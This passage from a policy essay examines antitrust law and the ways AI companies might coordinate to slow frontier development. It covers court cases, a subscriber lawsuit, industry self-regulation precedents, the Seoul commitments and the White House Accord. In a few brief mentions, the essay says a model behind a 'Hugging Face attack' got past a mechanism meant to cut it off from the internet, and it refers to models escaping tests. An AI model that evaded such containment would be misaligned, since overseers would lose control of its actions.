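The legal risk depends on what binds the companies to the third step. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and a serious risk if they sign a pausing agreement. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a pausing agreement, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. If each company signs only because it knows the others are signing,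 a court may also infer that they all agreed with one another. Alaga and Schuett's last version, in which a law requires the pause, largely avoids the problem.

### Engineers and carmakers

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

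Companies that defend a slowdown by saying competition makes AI dangerous make the same kind of argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to them, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, so the size of the risk is the better distinction. A narrow agreement would also help their case. The engineers' rule covered every project, however simple, while a pause that begins only when a model fails a test would leave companies free to compete on everything else.

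Carmakers provide two closer comparisons, because they held back technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American manufacturers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share their patents on the equipment, which seemed to serve the public, but according to the government they had also agreed that none of them would install it before a common date. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models.

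The companies settled that October without admitting anything. They accepted a consent decree, a court order agreed to by both sides, that barred them from such arrangements. A settlement sets no precedent for other courts, but this one helps explain why officials distrust competitors who say they are cooperating for the public's benefit. The companies had all promised to wait, so no competitor was left to show that the work could go faster.

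The carmakers delayed a protection, while AI companies would be delaying the source of the danger. This difference matters a great deal morally, but less under Section 1, which protects competition in both cases. Frontier companies could also repeat what the government accused the carmakers of doing in their own safety work, if they agreed that none would adopt a costly new safeguard until all were ready.

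In a similar case in July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros. Daimler also took part but paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. For more than five years, the companies had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. They had not fixed prices, and this was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel.

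The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tanks and common quality requirements for the liquid. By the same reasoning, frontier companies could probably lawfully agree on a format for safety tests. A joint ceiling on capability is much riskier, because the EU treaty expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development.

Customers of AI companies might get safer models from a slowdown, whereas the carmakers' customers got dirtier cars than they could have had. EU law allows some restrictive agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but the companies would have to prove that theirs qualifies. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law, and looked for ways to design it that raise fewer competition concerns.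 An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so the agreement could still break EU law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide.

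The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them, which lowers the value of a subscription (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). They seek a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct, and triple damages. If a slowdown made a subscription worth one dollar a month less to 50 million people for a year, they would have lost 600 million dollars, and the companies would owe triple that, or 1.8 billion dollars.

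No ruling on the claim had become public by early December.

The plaintiffs do not dispute that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs would accept a company slowing down by itself but object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint.

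The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the replies of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver, and two days after the essay Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue this shows that the companies knew they were coordinating and meant to go ahead anyway.

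Public statements can form an agreement, since the law does not require secrecy. A public offer can also lead to government enforcement even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. But it acted under a different statute, which private plaintiffs cannot use, so the subscribers have to show that the other companies accepted.

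It is hard to say what the companies accepted, because none of their replies specified a speed or a date. A court could easily read the replies as support for a policy that the companies might agree on later. Amodei's request for a waiver is also ambiguous, because he may be waiting for permission before acting.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which may be the plaintiffs' most useful fact. Discussing test methods would probably have been lawful, but if the companies discussed how fast to train their next models, the plaintiffs would have much stronger evidence than a series of posts. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages to find out what the companies discussed.

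Private plaintiffs would still have to prove that the agreement harmed them. A subscriber, for example, would need to show that a better model would have been released sooner without the agreement, and that the delay did not result from a company's own decision to fix its security.

### Asking the government together

Competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers, and extended it in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). Frontier companies can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the speed of AI development. Fortune reports that the subscribers do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption.

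The protection for lobbying covers the companies' request to government, but not a private agreement to slow down while they wait for an answer. It also does not always cover attempts to influence private bodies that set standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a private fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down the use of plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held that this was not protected lobbying, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code. A company that manipulated an industry committee on AI safety standards could be liable for the same reason.

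The employees' July 2026 statement asked the US government for help, so it looks like protected lobbying. The subscribers still cite it as a sign that the coordination had begun by then. A court could allow this, because the Supreme Court said in *Pennington* that judges may admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct.

### Waivers, letters and laws

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and did not think officials would need to take part. Altman replied that the work of building confidence in AI safety need not wait for an exemption or legislation. They disagree less than the plaintiffs' account suggests. Altman is right about outside evaluators and common tests, which companies can probably use under current law. But the capability limits that OpenAI proposed on 30 November belong in the riskiest row of the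 table. A waiver that covered only conversations would let companies discuss such limits but would not protect the companies if they adopted one.

| Remedy | Who grants it | Does it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for competitors | Justice Department and FTC | No |
| A review letter or advisory opinion on one plan | Justice Department or FTC | No |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president, after review by antitrust officials | It gives the companies a defence |
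| An exemption | Congress | Yes, within its terms |
| A law that sets the limit itself | Congress | Largely, because the companies are obeying the law |

The federal agencies can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. A true waiver therefore has to come from Congress or rest on a power Congress has already given the president.

Agency guidance would still be useful, because there is very little now. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained. By July 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked them to cover AI safety and security, and the Mercatus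 Center, a research centre that favours free markets, asked for more certainty about joint standards and safety testing. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason.

A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. Such letters can take months, but in March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. A letter would be more useful for a plan to share tests than for a joint limit on the pace of development, where private lawsuits are a greater risk.

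The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Most of the Act has an expiry date, but this section does not. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in August 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and other medical goods. Officials have mostly used the power to increase supplies, so an agreement to hold production back would be unusual. The attorney general would also have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the purpose.

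All these remedies depend on officials, several of whom have been hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called their effort "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). By that account the companies wanted a broad exemption, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

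Senators were more receptive. Earlier in 2026 they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which was still under negotiation, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term, is a statute that requires companies to stop at certain capability thresholds. The companies would then be obeying the government instead of each other.

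### Could an exemption shelter a cartel?

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether existing law could handle agreements between competitors to slow the release of new AI capabilities, or whether companies needed an exemption or guidance. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and several suggested review letters or advisory opinions. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

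The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel, and it published selected anonymous answers without counting them. The survey is therefore a better guide to the arguments than to how many experts hold each view. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the decision in the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition, and feared that officials who tried would soon be asked to weigh every other social goal too. A third wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they did not act on incentives to protect the public.

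In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Motives are hard to judge because, in the simple game, both companies do better by holding back together than by racing, even before the payoffs include any harm. Two companies that cared nothing about safety would therefore want the same agreement as two that cared a great deal, because they could save money on training, keep selling old models and wait for weaker competitors to give up.

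The protection an antitrust exemption gives a cartel depends on what the exemption permits. If companies may delay releases together, customers go without new products and get nothing in return until the delay ends. If companies may only cap research computing, they can use the spare chips to serve customers, as Larsen and Dean propose, and this could make existing models cheaper. But limiting research to a percentage of each company's computing power also protects companies that are already ahead. A challenger with a tenth of the leader's computing power could put only a tenth as much into research, so the cap would need an exception for companies well behind the frontier.

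Congress could also restrict an exemption to a few named safety measures, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, and set an early expiry date. Section 708 already requires a government official to chair the meetings where companies negotiate a voluntary agreement, and it requires a full transcript, so antitrust officials can see whether the discussion stayed on safety.

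## What industry self-regulation has achieved

Even if the law lets AI companies agree on a slower pace, they still have to keep the agreement. Other professions and industries have tried to restrain themselves. Molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect their plants in 1979, and chemical manufacturers adopted a common safety code in 1989. The biologists and nuclear operators largely succeeded, but the chemical manufacturers mostly did not.

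### The biologists' moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, so many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had planned.

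In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Most other work could continue.

Any laboratory with the right enzymes could have broken the moratorium, the letter set no penalty for doing so, and biologists compete fiercely to be first. But they get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, which would have exposed the breach. Many also depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the signatories had asked to draw up guidelines. No breach ever came to light.

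The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The NIH issued similar guidelines in 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

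The scientists at Asilomar were not selling products. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the moratorium, but Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Restraint became harder once there was a market to win. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. In 1978 Genentech and its partners won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. They built the gene from chemicals, which let them avoid the strict rules for natural human DNA. A limit on pretraining could similarly push AI companies towards reinforcement learning.

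### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it hurt the whole industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, made other companies shut down similar reactors for modifications and stopped licensing new reactors for most of a year. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company with a nuclear plant joined, more than 50 in total.

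INPO's members agreed to limit carelessness, and any of them could have defected by saving money on training and maintenance. Enforcement works in stages:

1. Every two years or so, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends about two weeks watching how people run a plant.
2. The team writes a confidential report, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.
3. INPO shows the grades to all the chief executives at a closed meeting, where the worst performers have to face the others.
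4. A mutual insurer, which the companies own together, requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
5. If a company still does not improve, INPO can go to the NRC, which has the power to close the plant.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had taken the last step twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The companies also have a direct financial interest in the safety of one another's plants, because federal law makes every reactor owner in the country contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers.

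INPO relied heavily on the regulator, as the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the closure, INPO told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

INPO still operates. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 but only about one by the early 1990s. The NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. Both INPO and the NRC also missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

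The operators had two advantages that AI companies lack. Most were regional monopolies whose prices the state controlled, so a careless operator could not take a careful one's customers. Safety also made them money, because a plant that breaks down less sells more electricity. INPO never had to ask its members to produce less, and American reactors went from less than 60 percent of their possible output in 1980 to almost 90 percent by 2000.

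### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful manufacturer could do little to save its own reputation.

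In October 1989 the chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Chris Jahn, the council's current head, said that an accident at any company, member or not, "gives us a black eye". He was speaking to 3E, which sells compliance services to chemical companies.

Members adopted six codes with more than 100 management practices. They promised to keep reducing waste, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by 2000 it had expelled nobody for breaking the codes, and antitrust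 rules limited the other penalties it could use.

King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their toxic emissions, for the years 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They worked as follows:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol.
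2. For each branch of the industry in each year, they calculated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit.
3. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure, and averaged the scores of each company's plants.
4. They compared how much members and non-members improved from one year to the next, allowing for differences such as size and how dirty they had been to start with.

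The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade, but King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Members had tended to be dirtier than similar companies when the programme began. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, perhaps because environmental groups and the press put more pressure on them, while members kept improving at about their old rate.

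A company could also use membership as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If outsiders cannot tell which members take the code seriously, a careless company gets as much protection from criticism as a careful one and has less reason to improve.

The evidence that Responsible Care did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. King and Lenox also compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look worse by comparison.

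Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised a further problem: companies chose whether to join, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not show. To account for this, they looked at the pressures on a company's other plants. If Dow Chemical joins because of local demands on its New Jersey plant, for example, its Louisiana plant enters the programme for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. In their final estimate, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year at the time, so joining offset almost four years of that decline.

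From 2005 the association required outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents. One likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system, not how much it pollutes.

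Responsible Care still exists, and according to 3E's article, its members are three times safer than chemical companies outside the association. But members are larger than average and chose to join, so a simple comparison cannot show that the programme made them safer.

### Why some efforts held

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that self-regulation is difficult because its failure often hurts the whole industry. A company that pays for a safeguard therefore shares the benefit with its competitors.

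Suppose a safeguard costs a company 10 million dollars a year and spares the whole industry 40 million in expected losses. In an industry of five equal companies, a company that adopts the safeguard gets 8 million back, for a net loss of 2 million. With 50 companies its net loss is 9.2 million, and with 150 it is 9.7 million. If inspectors catch half of the companies that skip the safeguard, the penalty must exceed 4 million dollars in the smallest industry and 18 million in the other two. Self-regulation is much easier with few members, but even five companies need a penalty.

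| | Biologists | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A small profession | More than 50 | 130 to 160 | About five |
| Does one member's accident hurt the rest? | They feared it would | Yes, in money and licences | Yes, in reputation | Little so far |
| Penalty for defection | Exposure, and later loss of grants | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, closure | None in practice | Bad publicity |
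| Regulator in the background | The NIH, through its grants | The NRC, which can close plants | One that enforces the law but not the code | In the US, mainly one that tests models |
| Commercial rivalry | Little until 1976 | Little | Strong | Very strong |

Three cases are too few to show which row matters most. INPO had nearly every advantage, so its success does not show which ones it needed. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The later studies of certification fit this idea, since outside auditors alone made little difference.

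AI companies' main advantage in regulating themselves is that there are few of them. Five companies can meet in one room, and each would bear a large share of any damage to the industry.

AI companies are less likely than nuclear operators to be hurt by each other's accidents. OpenAI does not seem to have lost customers over the Hugging Face attack, so Anthropic and Google probably lost none either. Rivals could even gain from an accident, because a business can switch models much more easily than a household can switch power stations. A catastrophe would hurt all the companies, but it might also leave them unable to respond. Three Mile Island was useful because it frightened nuclear operators into acting and left them able to do so.

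AI companies share a reputation, so an accident at one may lead voters to demand laws for all. This gives the companies a motive to regulate themselves, but King and Lenox warn about this kind of motive. Fishermen who overfish reduce their own catch, whereas companies that want to protect their reputation can try to influence public opinion without fixing the underlying problem.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

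Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes advice on testing and helps pay for safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

The Forum resembles the part of Responsible Care in which companies taught each other good practice. This kind of teaching can work without penalties when a company gains from what it learns, such as when a rival explains how a model escaped from a test. But the Forum does not inspect or grade its members and has no power to slow any of them down.

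Sixteen companies promised more in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four others signed later. Each company agreed to publish a policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

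By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a policy by March 2025. These included the five leading American companies, although xAI had published only a draft. It had promised to finish the policy within three months but took about six.

Publishing a policy was also easier than following it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model, and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the only consequence was some bad publicity.

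The promise to stop has had one partial test, OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026. The company paused partly because of the "Critical" threshold in its policy, which suggests that a written threshold can influence a company's decisions, although the pause also followed an accident.

The main weakness of the Seoul commitments, which Responsible Care shares, is that each company sets its own standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since revised their policies to take account of what rivals do. Either company could follow its new policy fully and still do something the old one would have ruled out. Chemical companies could at least be compared through a public register of emissions. AI has no such register, so nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on the companies that signed in Seoul.

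### The standards body planned in September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's 12 September essay called for a slower pace, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the collaboration three days after the essay. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane compared the effort to the way airlines help each other with safety, an awkward comparison because a federal regulator can ground an airline.

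The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

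Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

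By late September they intended to go ahead without government oversight and to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 describes four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
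- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The third task could fix the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, because one body would decide what every company's promise requires. Common rules for incident reports could also produce something like the chemical industry's register, if the reports are public.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but several members doubted it had the resources to keep up. The center can examine a model but cannot order a company to stop training it, so it is a much weaker backstop than the NRC. The White House Accord, which followed a few days later, is also voluntary.

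Stan reported that the companies had not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. This matters because FINRA's strength comes from the law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA regulates thousands of firms, which suggests that a self-regulator can work with a large membership if it has compulsory membership and real penalties. Without these, the new authority would look more like Responsible Care after 2005, which had certified auditors but no real penalties.

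Its independence is also uncertain. People familiar with the plan said the group had considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as scientific advisers, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject very well, but it is harder to call them outsiders. METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, and the authority would certify evaluators, so Barnes might have to help set the standards for her own organisation. Christiano would be advising a body that oversees OpenAI.

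Companies that did not help design the authority are also suspicious of it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open-weight models out of the first round of assessments, and to add them later if their models became capable enough. This would spare smaller companies some expense at first, but they would later have to meet standards written by their largest competitors. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

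None of the authority's four tasks involves slowing down. The same was true of INPO and Responsible Care, whose members promised to work more carefully but did not promise to produce less. Only the biologists gave up work they wanted to do. They paused a short list of experiments for seven months, before most of them had anything to sell. Their pause is the closest precedent for one in AI, and it suggests that a narrow pause with an early review date has the best chance. It offers much less support for a slowdown of a year or two among companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

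The companies could create some of the missing penalties themselves. They could set up a mutual insurer that charged more when evaluators found poor safeguards, or each put down a deposit that it would forfeit for breaking the agreement. Antitrust law might block a joint penalty for moving too fast, and the deposits would have to be enormous, because a deposit deters a company only if it is worth more than the lead the company could gain by defecting. Members would also need a reason to stay. A nuclear operator that left INPO would have lost its insurance and drawn the NRC's attention, whereas an AI company could leave the new authority and keep training its next model.

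## Government accords and binding law

A company can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement or withdraw from it later, but a law applies whether or not the company agrees to it. Governments can also punish companies that break a law, which nobody can do under the Seoul commitments. And companies that slow down because a statute requires it are largely safe from the antitrust claims they would risk under a private agreement.

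The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from racing. In the game between two companies, a company gains 2 by racing while its rival holds back, so a penalty above 2 would keep both from racing if regulators caught every violation. If they caught half, the penalty would have to be above 4, and if they caught one in ten, above 20. A law with small fines or few inspectors could leave the companies racing.

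In early December 2026, the United States had a voluntary accord, a state law in California and several bills, but no federal law that limited frontier AI development.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six technology executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should set up:

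1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

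The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards, but they promised nothing about the pace of AI development. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of them already had some of these controls, and that the controls had not always worked. The model behind the Hugging Face attack had got past a mechanism meant to cut it off from the internet.

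The accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after the companies had met its AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
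| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

A company can hire an auditor in a day, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only an aim, and it will be more useful at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

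A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

A breach could still have consequences under older laws. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has sued businesses for breaking their published privacy promises. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the AI task force. But the FTC would need a promise specific enough to show that a company had broken it, such as a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December rather than one to have robust controls, which is a matter of opinion.

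The accord also leaves out anyone who didn't want to join. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House lunch where the executives agreed on it, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both train their own models and rent computing power to frontier companies.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, Microsoft signed a different document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with nine other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six countries, including France and Canada. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

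The two documents partly fill each other's gaps. Google and Meta signed only the White House Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. The Paris Call involves several governments and provides for warning other companies when something goes wrong, while the White House Accord now has dates and calls for an auditor without the qualifier "where appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, but neither document limits how fast they can train their next models.

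### What California and the European Union already require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model above its compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

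Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company breaks its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company still chooses what to promise. It can also loosen the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows changes like Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which made the company's duty to delay depend on its lead over competitors.

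The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for developers whose models pose a systemic risk. They must test those models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

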